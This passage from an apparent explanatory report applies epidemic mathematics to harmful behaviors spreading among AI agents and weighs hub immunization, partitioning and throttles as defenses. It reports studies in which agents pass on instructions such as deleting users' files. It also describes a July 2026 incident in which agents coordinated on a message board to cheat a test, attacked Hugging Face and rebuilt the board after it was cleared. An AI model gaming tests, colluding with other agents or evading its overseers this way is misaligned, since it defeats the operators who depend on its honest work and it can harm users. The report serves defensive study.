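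Adoption was much lower in a second layout, where the first agent could message only one teammate, which could reach the other four. Those four would hear of the cause only if the teammate took it up and passed it on. If the teammate did so half the time, and each of the four then adopted the cause half the time, average adoption among the four would be 25%, compared with 50% if the first agent could message them directly. In half of the runs, none of the four would be exposed. Adoption was also lower because the researchers had refined the instructions in teams where the first agent could message everyone. That process favored original messages that persuade well, but did little to select for messages that hold up when retold.

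Their chain experiment tested retelling directly. Two agents met for ten turns each and kept only their files afterward. Agents whose files would prompt them to spread the material then met fresh agents, and the share converted at each hop gave an estimate of q for that hop. When the researchers refined the material on two-hop chains, some causes lasted for ten hops. They also tested instructions to carry out an action, from creating a file containing an advertisement to deleting a user's files. The adoption rate for these instructions dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The weak two-hop spread in the coding team therefore resulted from that material and that layout, and not every behavior will fade after one hop.

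The models' order of susceptibility also changed in the chain. GPT-5.4 had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, but it was about as susceptible to the action instructions as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in both settings. Because a model's q varies with the type of behavior and contact, an operator has to measure it for each combination. Agents with no task were easier to convert, agents that met through what looked like social media were harder to convert, and a short warning stopped the spread almost completely.

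The researchers recorded why attempts failed, which separates an agent's silence from the other agent's refusal.

| Where the affected agent kept the material | Converted the other agent | Did not try, or tried inadequately | Other agent did not adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent, planted by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agents, in their standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
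| Later agents, in other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The first agent converted 62% of the agents it made a proper attempt to convert, and later agents with the material in their standing instructions converted 71%. Later agents were therefore no less persuasive, but they more often failed to bring the subject up. About 88% of later affected agents had the material in their standing instructions, so the average conversion rate per meeting was about 50%. By the 1/p rule, the material could grow if each agent met more than two others.

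The same methods failed on a social network. The researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and comment, and found no post whose wording alone was enough to spread it to a second hop. They then searched posts from the real Moltbook up to March 2026 and found about 2,000, by about 400 authors, written to get other agents to repeat them. In the most prominent case, seven accounts posting in sync produced most of the traffic. A few other agents followed the posts' instructions, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did. The posts kept converting new agents directly, but those agents converted hardly anyone, so R was close to zero despite the large volume of activity.

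### From adoption rates to R

Suppose an operator's logs show that an affected agent exposes three others before it stops, and that 40% of exposed agents adopt the behavior and pass it on. Then

R = c × q = 3 × 0.4 = 1.2,

and each generation is 20% larger than the last. To bring R below 1 with three contacts each, q must fall below one third. With q at 0.3, R is 0.9 and the average outbreak reaches ten agents. The operator could instead leave q at 0.4 and reduce the contacts to fewer than 2.5.

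Measurement error can easily make it unclear whether a network is above or below the threshold. If the 40% came from 8 adoptions in 20 exposures, the true q could be from about 19% to 64%, and R from 0.6 to 1.9. The operator would need about 200 exposures to tell a q of 40% from a q of one third.

The harm rates from RogueHandoff-20 cannot be used as R, because R also depends on how many other agents each harmful agent exposes. The 85% harm rate for deepseek-v4-flash would give an R of about 2.6 if every agent that did harm also exposed three others, and 85% of those did the same. If each agent handed its work to a single successor, R would be 0.85, and no adoption rate could raise it above 1. If the agents that did harm exposed no others, R would be zero. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their own results, and say that contact and recovery rates have to come from experiments on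 whole groups of agents.

Such experiments can count R directly by recording which agent converted which. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that pass between agents' memories, does this in a simulated population. R fell below 1 as fewer uninfected agents remained, so an operator who took the first measurement late in an outbreak would conclude that the behavior had never been dangerous. Late measurements are also too low because agents affected near the end of a run have little time to convert anyone. The study therefore gives no values for agents affected after step 30, about 20 steps before the runs ended. The typical gap between an agent's infection and the infections it caused was 10 steps, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 16 steps. An operator should follow each early case for at least that long before recording how many others it converted.

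The longest chain in that study came from one of the less susceptible models, because with enough agents and time even a low rate of onward spread can sustain a long chain. Ranking models by adoption rate is therefore not a reliable way to predict which one will produce the longest chain.

New seeds can also distort a direct count, as on Moltbook, where seven accounts kept the traffic going. To avoid this, *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that build up their own skills, includes a condition in which the attacker adds no new entries, so any further growth comes from the agents. Its five rounds were too few to show whether the behavior would have died out or taken over.

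### Networks that mix different models

Many networks run more than one model, so a single q averages agents that respond very differently. The review *Mathematical epidemiology* explains that when groups differ in susceptibility, one has to track new cases in each group separately. *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts, 2010) shows how to do this with a next-generation matrix. Each entry is the expected number of new cases of one type that a single case of the same or another type produces. As in the earlier example of networked and tool agents, R is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix.

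Suppose half the agents in a network run model A and half run model B. Agents running model A adopt the behavior after 70% of exposures, and agents running model B after 10%, so the average q is 0.4. Each affected agent exposes three others. If developers group agents mostly by model, an average of 2.4 of the three run the same model as the affected agent and 0.6 run the other. Multiplying each number of exposures by the recipient's adoption rate gives the matrix.

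| | From one affected A | From one affected B |
|---|---|---|
| New affected A | 2.4 × 0.7 = 1.68 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| New affected B | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 2.4 × 0.1 = 0.24 |

For a matrix with two rows and two columns, the largest eigenvalue is

R = ½ (T + √(T² − 4D)),

where T is the sum of the two diagonal entries, here 1.92, and D is the determinant, here 1.68 × 0.24 − 0.42 × 0.06 = 0.378. This gives R ≈ 1.70. The simple calculation, with three contacts and an average q of 0.4, gives 1.2. It is too low because the behavior soon circulates almost entirely among A agents, which mostly expose other A agents. Once the mix has settled, about 24 of every 25 newly affected agents run model A.

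If the developers mixed the teams evenly, each affected agent would expose 1.5 agents of each model, and R would be exactly 1.2. The average gives the correct R in that case because the models of the agents an affected agent exposes no longer depend on its own model.

The matrix also shows where extra resistance would help. Halving model A's adoption rate to 35% lowers R from 1.70 to 0.86, while halving model B's to 5% lowers it only to 1.69. Testers who focus on model B, which already resists best, will therefore hardly affect the spread.

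Below the threshold, a matrix version of 1/(1 − R) gives the average outbreak size for each kind of starting agent. With model A's rate halved, an outbreak reaches 7.5 agents on average if it starts in an A agent and 3.4 if it starts in a B agent.

R counts conversions per generation, and a generation may take minutes in one network and days in another. A high R therefore does not by itself mean fast growth, as Diekmann and colleagues point out. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the time between infections depended mainly on how often the schedule gave agents a turn, and was the same for every model.

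### Why most outbreaks can die while R is above 1

An R of 1.2 may describe a network where nearly every affected agent converts one or two others, or one where most convert nobody and a few convert many. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 43% of the agents affected by step 30 infected no one, and the top 20% accounted for 62% of the onward infections. Some unevenness would arise by luck even among identical agents. If every affected agent exposed three others and converted each with probability 0.4, about 22% (0.6³) would convert nobody.

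*Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, a study of how new diseases take hold, gives a method for calculating how often outbreaks die out. Let s be the chance that an outbreak starting from one agent dies out. If that agent converts two others, both of their outbreaks have to die out, which happens with probability s². If it converts three, the probability is s³, and so on. Averaging over the number of conversions must give s again. For agents that each expose exactly three others, the condition is

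s = (0.6 + 0.4s)³,

and its smallest solution is about 0.56. The table compares this network with one where contacts are uneven but the average is still three.

| Contacts of affected agents | R | Affected agents that convert nobody | Outbreaks that die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each exposes 3 others | 1.2 | 22% | 56% |
| Nine in ten expose 1 other; one in ten exposes 21 | 1.2 | 54% | 93% |

The shortcut 1/R gives 83% here, which is between the two. It assumes that affected agents make contacts at a steady rate but stay affected for random lengths of time.

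Ten outbreaks in a row would die out about 48% of the time in the uneven network, even though R is above the threshold, compared with about 0.3% of the time in the even network. The rare outbreak that grows in the uneven network usually does so because the behavior has reached an agent with 21 contacts, which then converts eight others on average. An operator who has seen ten outbreaks die out should therefore check whether any of them reached one of the best-connected agents.

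## Choosing which agents to protect first

Large outbreaks in an uneven network usually pass through the best-connected agents, so an operator who can protect only a few agents has good reason to start with those. An agent is fully protected, or immunized, when it can neither adopt the behavior nor pass it on. An operator can immunize an agent by, for instance, having a person or a separate model check what it reads and sends. These checks take time and money, so the operator needs to know how many agents to immunize, and which ones, to bring R below 1.

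### The threshold on uneven networks

Let b be the rate at which an affected agent converts any one contact, divided by the rate at which it recovers. If an affected agent has a 2% chance per hour of converting each contact and stays affected for five hours on average, b is 0.1. Early in an outbreak, when almost no other agent is affected, an affected agent with k contacts converts about bk of them before it recovers.

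If all agents had the same degree, R would simply be b times that degree. In an uneven network, the behavior reaches some agents more often than others, because every link is a way in. An agent with 40 links sits at the end of ten times as many links as an agent with 4. If P(k) is the share of agents with degree k and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree, an agent at the end of a random link has degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩. Once affected, it converts bk others. Adding up over all degrees gives

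R = Σ [kP(k)/⟨k⟩] × bk = b⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩,

where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. The behavior persists when this exceeds 1. The square appears because a hub contributes twice: the behavior reaches it easily, and it then exposes many others.

In a network where 90 agents have degree 4, 10 have degree 40, and b = 0.1, the average degree is 7.6 and the average squared degree is 174.4. R is therefore 0.1 × 174.4/7.6, or about 2.29. An operator who multiplied b by the average degree would get 0.76 and wrongly conclude that outbreaks die out. The 10 hubs are a tenth of the agents but have 53% of the link ends.

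### Random protection and hub protection compared

If the operator immunizes a random share g of the agents, every affected agent loses that share of its possible converts, and R falls to (1 − g) × 2.29. R reaches 1 when g is about 0.56, so the operator must immunize 57 agents.

Immunizing hubs removes the largest terms from the sum of squares. The ordinary agents contribute 90 × 16 = 1,440 to that sum, and each hub contributes 1,600. With h hubs immunized,

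R = 0.1 × [1,440 + 1,600 × (10 − h)] / 760.

The total of all the degrees stays at 760 because the links to immunized hubs still exist, although the behavior can no longer spread through them. Immunizing six hubs lowers R to 1.03, and immunizing seven lowers it to 0.82. Immunizing seven well-chosen agents therefore achieves as much as immunizing 57 random ones.

The gap widens as the hubs get larger. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2002), in *Immunization of complex networks*, studied scale-free networks, in which most nodes have few links but a few have very many. As such a network grows, ⟨k²⟩ keeps growing, so the share of nodes that can safely go without immunity shrinks toward zero. They simulated an infection with b = 0.25 on networks of 10,000 to 1,000,000 nodes. On a network with fairly evenly distributed links, immunizing about 38.5% of nodes at random stopped the infection. On a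 large enough scale-free network, random immunization failed unless it covered every node, but immunizing the best-connected 16% ended the infection. On a 6,313-node map of part of the internet, immunizing a random quarter of nodes reduced the infection by less than half.

For the same settings, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's approximate formula gives only about 7%, rather than 16%. An operator should therefore treat a calculated number of hubs as a minimum and immunize several more.

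The figures of 57 and 7 come from a similar approximation, which physicists call mean-field. It treats links as random apart from the agents' degrees and ignores that connected agents tend to be affected at the same time. This is crude for a small network with large hubs. It gives each hub about 21 links to other hubs, although there are only nine others, so many pairs of hubs would need two or three separate links, such as a message channel and a shared file. If each pair can have only one link, and every hub is linked to every other, R is 1.59. The operator then needs to protect only 38 random agents or 5 hubs, so protecting hubs is still more than seven times as efficient.

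Real protection will also let some of the behavior through. If it stops 80% of conversions, the operator must protect eight hubs instead of seven. If it stops only half, protecting all ten hubs leaves R at 1.24, so the operator must also protect ordinary agents or strengthen the protection. Protecting all ten hubs is enough only if the protection stops at least 62% of conversions.

### Working from an incomplete map

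Ranking agents by degree requires a count of every agent's contacts, which an operator may not have. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003), in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, found a way to reach hubs without one, called acquaintance immunization:

1. Pick an agent at random.
2. Pick one of its contacts at random.
3. Immunize the contact, not the agent picked first.
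4. Repeat until the budget runs out or R is low enough.

The method works because a random contact of a random agent is more likely to be a hub than the agent itself. In the 100-agent network, the probabilities are 53% for the contact and 10% for the agent. By the mean-field calculation, about 18 picks are enough to reach the threshold. Because some picks repeat, they immunize about 14 different agents, of which 6 on average are hubs. Any one set of 18 picks may do better or worse, so the operator should allow for a few extra.

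Cohen and colleagues calculated that their method requires immunizing about 25% of nodes in scale-free networks where random immunization requires nearly all of them, and simulations with a million nodes matched this result. They also describe a stricter version that immunizes only nodes picked at least twice. In the 100-agent network, this version takes about 40 picks but immunizes only about 8 agents, so it suits an operator who finds it easier to read logs than to protect agents.

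For AI agents, the second step should use logs of messages and file reads instead of asking the agents. Cohen and colleagues expect their method to be harder to manipulate than one that relies on people's estimates of how many contacts they have. The same should hold for AI agents, since an agent that hides its contacts still appears in the logs of the agents it writes to. But the method cannot find a hub whose links leave no record.

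Another option requires knowing only each agent's own degree. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani propose immunizing a share 1 − 1/(bk) of the agents with degree k, or none of them if bk is below 1. In the example, bk is 0.4 for ordinary agents and 4 for hubs, so the operator immunizes three-quarters of the hubs and none of the ordinary agents.

| Method | What the operator must know | Agents to immunize in the 100-agent network |
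|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing about contacts | 57 |
| Acquaintance, one pick | The contacts of about 18 agents | About 14 |
| Acquaintance, two picks | The contacts of up to 40 agents | About 8 |
| Share set by own degree | The value of b and each agent's degree | 8 |
| Highest degree first | Which agents have the most contacts | 7 |

All these methods assume lasting immunity, but a reset agent can adopt the behavior again. *Halting viruses in scale-free networks* (Dezső and Barabási, 2002) examines cures of this kind. It sets a node's cure rate proportional to k^α, where k is the node's number of links and a higher α favors hubs more strongly. At α = 0, every node has the same chance of a cure, and even a weakly infectious virus persists in a very large scale-free network. For any α above zero, there is again a threshold of infectiousness below which the virus dies out, equal to αm^(α−1),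 where m is the smallest number of links a node has. An operator who can identify hubs only roughly therefore still gains by favoring them. Simulations on 10,000 nodes matched the formula. Policies that favored hubs more strongly also needed fewer cures, because fewer nodes were infected at any time.

In the 100-agent network, resetting hubs more often can bring R below the threshold even if the total number of resets stays the same. Suppose affected agents recover only through the operator's routine resets. If the operator makes each agent's reset rate proportional to its degree, hubs get ten times as many resets as ordinary agents, and R falls from 2.29 to 0.76. An affected hub still exposes ten times as many agents per hour as an ordinary agent does, but for only a tenth as long. If reset rates are instead proportional to the square root of degree, hubs get about three times as many resets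 and R is 1.04, just above the threshold.

### Agents that connect separate groups

Ranking agents by degree can miss some that matter because of their position. Suppose the only link between two teams of thirty is an agent that copies finished work from one team's folder to the other's. That agent has two contacts, so it would rank near the bottom by degree, but immunizing it halves the largest outbreak that can start in either team.

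*Finding a Better Immunization Strategy* (Chen, Paul and colleagues, 2008) presents an algorithm that searches directly for nodes whose immunization would split a network. It divides the network into two groups joined only through a set of nodes called separators. It then tries moving separators into one of the groups and keeps a move if fewer separators remain. Immunizing the final separators cuts the network in two, and the algorithm can divide each part again until no group is larger than the operator will accept.

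On model networks, partitioning took 30–50% fewer immunizations than ranking nodes once by degree, and 5–10% fewer than ranking them again after each removal. The reductions were often larger on real networks, which tend to contain natural communities. On a network of 310,136 Swedish workplaces linked by people who share a household, partitioning took about 30% fewer immunizations than ranking once and 15% fewer than repeated ranking. On a map of the internet, it took about 50% fewer than either. Chen and colleagues explain that removing hubs breaks off many tiny clusters, and the immunizations used to isolate them are largely wasted. In simulated epidemics with the same number of immunizations, partitioning left a fifth to a tenth as many nodes infected as ranking by degree.

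Even after partitioning, one unrecorded path can reconnect two groups, and an outbreak may still take over the group where it starts. Partitioning suits an operator who trusts the map and fears one very large outbreak, but acquaintance immunization is safer when the map is poor.

### Treating a shared board as a link that can be protected

The largest hub in a network of agents is often a shared resource, such as the bug-fixing team's notes. An operator can map the notes as a single group link joining all thirty agents, rather than as hundreds of paths between pairs. The operator can then protect that link, for example by holding each entry for review or by letting only a few trusted agents write to the notes.

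In the earlier example, two-thirds of exposures passed through the notes, and closing them lowered R from 1.5 to 0.5. Keeping the notes open but adding a review that stops 80% of those exposures would lower R to 0.7. The operator would have to immunize 16 of the thirty agents at random to get the same result.

In *Adaptive Epidemic Dynamics on Hypergraphs with Group-Level Immunization and Rewiring*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,500 individuals who meet in groups of three. They compared two ways of protecting group links: switching off random groups, and switching off the groups whose members were most likely to be infected. With a small budget for switching off groups, the two methods did about equally well. With larger budgets, the targeted method needed to switch off fewer groups to eliminate the infection, and its advantage grew as the infection became more contagious.

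They also tested switching off 80% of the groups and then replacing them with new groups of randomly chosen members. The infection soon returned to its earlier level. This resembles the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI cleared one message board and agents built another. The result is a reason to keep a board open and protect it, rather than close it and let agents form a new one.

In the model, groups become less active as infection rises, as people avoid meetings during an epidemic. In a network of agents, however, a board full of working shortcuts attracts more readers. Li and colleagues found, surprisingly, that infection stayed lower if the new groups formed around the best-connected members, but this happened because groups with many infected members became less active. Operators should not copy this approach, because without that reaction the new groups would create larger hubs.

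### How few agents can overturn a convention

The most direct evidence on hubs among AI agents comes from an experiment about attacking a network. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents playing a naming game. Two agents meet, each picks one of two words based on its last five meetings, and both gain if the words match. After all the agents had settled on one word, the researchers replaced some of them with committed agents that always used the other. They then looked for the smallest committed group that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs.

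| Position of the committed agents | Median share needed, very uneven network | Median share needed, nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with few contacts | 35% | 15% |

In every condition, overturning a convention took the fewest committed agents when they were placed at hubs, though other positions sometimes tied. Position mattered much more in the uneven network, as the threshold formula predicts. The number of agents needed varied widely around the medians. With one model, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn certain conventions, while 27 of the conditions required at least 95% of the population.

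This experiment measured how difficult an attack is, but did not immunize any hubs to test how much harder that would make it. The committed agents never changed their word. An attacker shut out of the top 3% could move to the next-best-connected agents, which would still be better placed than random ones. The simulation also used tables of choice probabilities extracted from older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, instead of live agents. Agents benefit from choosing one word over another only when others agree, whereas a shortcut can help an agent finish its task even if no other agent uses it. The order of the three positions is therefore more likely to carry over to current agents than the percentages are.

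### Evidence from human networks

A few people can account for most of the harmful material in a social network. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) followed 664,391 registered US voters on the platform from August to November 2020. They counted political posts that linked to sites that look like news outlets but lack their editorial standards. A group of 2,107 "supersharers", 0.3% of the panel, shared 80% of these links. The researchers found little sign of automation. On average, three-quarters of a supersharer's posts were retweets, so these people mostly amplified what others had written.

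Targeting 0.3% of users would not remove 80% of the exposure, though. About 5.2% of the panel followed a supersharer. Supersharers supplied 24% of the fake news available to their average follower and were the only source for 11% of followers. So removing every supersharer would still leave the average follower with about three-quarters of the fake news they had before, unless others also stopped passing it on.

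Supersharers stood out mainly because they posted so much, not because they had the most contacts. The median supersharer ranked at the 86th percentile of the panel in network influence, which is high but far from the top. An operator should likewise use the logs to rank agents by how many others they actually expose in a day, not by how many they could reach. An agent with 40 possible contacts that writes to two of them is a lower priority than one with 15 that writes to all of them every hour.

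Baribi-Bartov and colleagues observed supersharers without intervening. The closest thing to a test of removal came when Twitter banned Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. McCabe and colleagues (2024) studied the effect in *Nature*, and Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation* reports that misinformation on the platform fell after the removals. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) compared vaccine content after the bans with a projection from earlier data. The odds that a piece of content came from the community around Trump's account fell to about a seventh of the projected level, but part of this drop later reversed.

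A before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of the fall the removals caused. Twitter removed the accounts within days of the riot, in the same month that the dispute over the election wound down and a new president took office. Interest in false claims about the election may have declined anyway, and some users may have left on their own. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of removing hubs, because Twitter banned one of the most-followed accounts in the world and tens of thousands of much smaller ones at almost the same time. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming accounts after the January 6th insurrection at the US Capitol* and *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* both describe the wider research on account removal as still divided.

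### Hubs that do useful work

In most agent networks, hubs exist because the work needs them. A coordinating agent hands out tasks, collects results and keeps other agents from duplicating work. Cutting it off may stop a harmful technique from spreading, but it also stops the project. Banning human supersharers would have had a similar drawback. The average supersharer posted about 16 political links a day, and fewer than 3 led to fake news sources, so a ban would mostly have removed other material.

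Immunizing a hub avoids much of this loss, because the hub can keep working while its messages are checked. But hubs handle more messages than most agents, so checking them may take more work than their number suggests. Suppose every link in the 100-agent network carries the same traffic. The seven hubs have 280 of the 760 link ends, or 37%, compared with about 57% for 57 random agents. If the work depends on the number of agents, protecting the hubs takes about one-eighth as much as protecting the random agents. If it depends on the number of messages, protecting the hubs takes about two-thirds as much. An operator can reduce the work by checking only what a hub passes on from other agents and letting routine task assignments through.

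### Hubs that others replace

Removing a hub can also let others take its place. When the social network Parler went offline from January 11 to February 25, 2021, rival fringe sites such as Gab and Rumble grew. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*, found that total activity on fringe sites increased while Parler was down.

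Agents replaced one another as coordinators in the July 2026 incident. The agent that founded the main message board met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget, and gave it its notes. That newcomer became the main coordinator of the agents' efforts to cheat the test. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, when other agents were coordinating the attack on Hugging Face.

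Immunizing this agent would therefore have directly removed only about a tenth of the assignments. The indirect effect might have been greater, because agents often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the leading coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. But other agents led the attack itself, and the coordinator was not central to it.

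All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by the time many runs ended together on July 12. Activity then fell, but this does not show what losing the coordinators alone would have done, because many other agents stopped too and the attack had so far produced no useful information about how to fool the scorer. The board was a better target than any single coordinator because it carried every coordinator's assignments, including those of coordinators that took over later.

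New hubs can also undo protection that worked at first. In the 100-agent network, immunizing seven hubs brings R to 0.82. If one ordinary agent grows to 40 contacts, R rises to 0.98, and if a second does, R reaches 1.13. An operator should therefore recalculate the ranking as the network changes, and leave immunized hubs in place so that other agents are less likely to replace them.

### Behaviors that start at the edge

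The threshold formula applies to simple contagion. If an agent instead adopts a behavior only once a quarter of its contacts have, an agent with 4 contacts needs one affected contact, while a hub with 40 needs ten. Such a behavior would start among agents with few contacts and reach the hubs late, so an operator who watched only hubs would miss its early spread.

Passaro and colleagues saw something similar in 6 of 115 comparisons. While the population was still disordered, agents with few contacts reached agreement sooner than hubs, which kept meeting neighbors that used conflicting words. By the time 80% of meetings were successful, hubs were ahead in all six. Agents in this game weigh several recent meetings before choosing a word, so conventions spread more like complex contagion than simple contagion, yet they were still easiest to overturn from hubs. Protecting hubs is therefore probably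 worthwhile for behaviors that need reinforcement to spread, too, although it may do little in the earliest stage.

In the model that Li and colleagues use, a member can become infected through a group only when all the others in it already are. A small enough outbreak therefore always dies out, however contagious the infection is, while a large one can sustain itself. For beliefs or goals that need this much reinforcement, the main danger is a tight-knit team in which several agents adopt at once, and the operator gains more from separating such teams than from ranking agents by degree. Partitioning the network also takes fewer immunizations, because a complex contagion needs several links to cross from one team to another. Immunizing all but one of the agents that connect two teams may be enough, provided that agents rarely adopt after hearing from a single source.

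## Limiting how fast and how widely content travels

Protecting hubs does not stop other agents from passing content on. An operator can also limit what every agent sends or reads, without knowing which agents matter most or which content is harmful. Engineers call such a limit a throttle.

| Throttle | How it works | Effect on spread |
|---|---|---|
| Message or contact cap | An agent may send only so many messages, or write to only so many new recipients, in a given time | Lowers c if the affected period stays the same |
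| Delay | Each message waits before delivery | Slows the spread but leaves R unchanged |
| Forwarding limit | An agent may pass a received item to only a few others | Lowers c for copied items |
| Lower ranking | A board or library lists unreviewed items further down | Lowers c if fewer agents read them |
| Pause on fast-spreading items | An item disappears after a set number of readers until someone checks it | Caps the readers of each item |
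| Sparser network | Each agent has fewer contacts | Lowers c if agents don't send more over the remaining links |

### Delaying an outbreak and stopping it

In the bug-fixing example, an affected agent exposes three others an hour for five hours on average, and one in ten of those exposed adopts the shortcut. Each affected agent therefore converts 0.3 others an hour and recovers at a rate of 0.2 an hour. The number affected grows by the difference, 10% an hour, and doubles about every seven hours. The table compares two ways of slowing this growth.

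| | Exposures per hour | Affected period | R | Number affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No throttle | 3 | 5 hours | 1.5 | Doubles every 7 hours |
| Half as many contacts per hour | 1.5 | 5 hours | 0.75 | Halves every 14 hours |
| Everything at half speed | 1.5 | 10 hours | 1.5 | Doubles every 14 hours |

Both throttles halve the hourly exposures, but only the first stops the outbreak. An affected agent in the last row has twice as long to make its contacts, so it still exposes 15 others.

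Whether a cap on contacts lowers R depends on what ends the affected period. If the operator resets every agent on a fixed schedule, the period stays the same and the cap lowers R. If a session ends when the agent finishes its task, an agent that waits longer for messages also stays affected longer. An operator who wants a throttle to stop outbreaks should therefore also limit how long sessions last.

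An agent's recovery can also depend on other agents. Some agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments persuaded affected agents to rewrite their files, and 24 of Google DeepMind's agents tried to raise the alarm. A cap on all messages slows these corrections along with the harmful material, so R may fall by less than the operator expects. Giving agents an unlimited channel to a person would avoid part of this problem, because a report to a person doesn't expose other agents to the harmful material.

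A delay alone is weaker than a cap. If every message in the example waits five hours, the outbreak doubles about every 16 hours, but R is still 1.5 because all the messages eventually arrive. The delay can lower R if the operator deletes an agent's waiting messages on discovering that the agent is affected. Suppose each agent stays affected until the operator discovers it, which happens at a random time, after five hours on average. About 63% of the harmful messages would then still be waiting when the operator discovered their sender, and deleting them would lower R to about 0.55.

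### Capping exposures rather than messages

If q is 0.1, a cap brings R below 1 when it limits each affected agent to exposing fewer than ten others while it is affected. For an agent affected for five hours, that means fewer than two an hour. If q is actually 0.2, the cap has to be half as high.

The cap should count readers, because one message can have many. A limit of two messages an hour does little if an agent can write to notes that 29 other agents read. A limit on the readers of each message is also weaker than a limit on the total, because an agent can send another message.

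Removing links between agents slows contagion only if it reduces the total exposure each agent sends. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models a false claim passing among agents that can adopt it, reject it or later correct it. If each link carries a fixed amount of exposure, the reproduction number R rises with the number of links. If each sender instead divides a fixed total among its contacts, R equals that total times the adoption probability, regardless of the number of contacts. Removing half of an agent's links therefore doesn't lower R if the agent sends twice as much over each remaining link.

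Niu and colleagues simulated both cases with 32 agents and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim. When exposure per link was fixed and the adoption probability was one third, increasing each agent's contacts from 16 to 30 raised R from 0.64 to 1.20 and the share of runs with an outbreak from about 5% to 20%. When each sender's total exposure was fixed, R did not change with the number of contacts. The chance of an outbreak still varied from 16% to 28% at an adoption probability of two thirds, so the number of contacts can have some effect on outbreaks even when R is constant.

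They also ran a small experiment with six agents using the model grok-4.3. The agents had two, four or five contacts each, and the researchers planted a false answer in one of them. That agent converted an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 neighbors, respectively. One third of the exposed neighbors adopted the answer in all three layouts, so the increase came entirely from additional exposures. This confirms the arithmetic but is weak evidence of how gullible agents are, because the researchers had shown each agent reliability scores for its own source and for its neighbors' reports, and the model followed the scores in all 420 decisions.

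Fewer contacts also leave agents with fewer opinions to check their own against. In Niu and colleagues' calculation, an agent whose sources are each independently right 65% of the time needs 16 contacts to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. With that many contacts and the exposure per link in their example, R exceeds 1 when more than about 52% of exposed agents adopt the behavior. Above that rate, no arrangement of links can both provide 90% accuracy and keep R from exceeding 1, so the operator has to reduce what each link carries or make the agents more resistant. Real agents often make the same mistakes, so extra contacts probably improve accuracy less than in this calculation.

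### What a throttle did to computer worms

Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, were an early reason to build throttles. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed limiting how often a computer can connect to machines it has not contacted recently. An infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one connects less often and mostly to the same machines.

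Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a version that works as follows:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five machines that the computer has contacted recently. Connections to these go through at once.
2. If the list has room, a new machine joins it and the connection goes through.
3. Otherwise the request joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the oldest request, along with any others for the same machine.
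4. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

The first three steps only delay a worm, but the fourth stops it. Ordinary use rarely produced a queue of more than a handful of requests, so a longer queue probably indicates a worm.

| Program | Connection attempts per second | Time until blocked | Connections allowed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLSlammer worm | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |
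| Nimda worm | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |

A slower worm can get through. The throttle releases one attempt a second, so if a worm made two attempts a second, the queue would grow by one each second and the worm would run for about 100 seconds before the throttle blocked it. An attacker who knows the limit can easily stay under it. A worm that contacts one new machine a second would never fill the queue, and could try 86,400 machines in a day.

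Throttles slowed the Nimda worm substantially only when most computers had them. Twycross and Williamson released the worm among 16 computers, and without throttles it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the computers made little difference. With three quarters throttled, the worm reached only about half the computers in the same period and had not reached all 16 after 70 minutes. With every computer throttled, it did not spread at all. A throttle limits only what a computer sends, so a throttled computer can still catch the worm from an unthrottled one. An operator who limits only some teams of agents should expect harmful behavior to spread from the unlimited teams to the limited ones in the same way.

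Applied to AI agents, this design would catch an agent that suddenly writes to dozens of strangers, but it would miss the cases in which techniques have actually spread. An agent that adds one line to its team's notes makes no new contact. In the DeepMind case, agents were exposed to false proofs by browsing the library, not through messages from whoever wrote them.

Activity on the July board probably wouldn't have triggered a per-agent cap either. About 1,200 agents left some 70,000 messages and files there in five days, an average of about 12 a day each. Many were active for only part of that time, so they posted faster while working, but most were probably still far less conspicuous than a worm. A sudden rise in total traffic on a shared server would have been easier to notice than any one agent's traffic.

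### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

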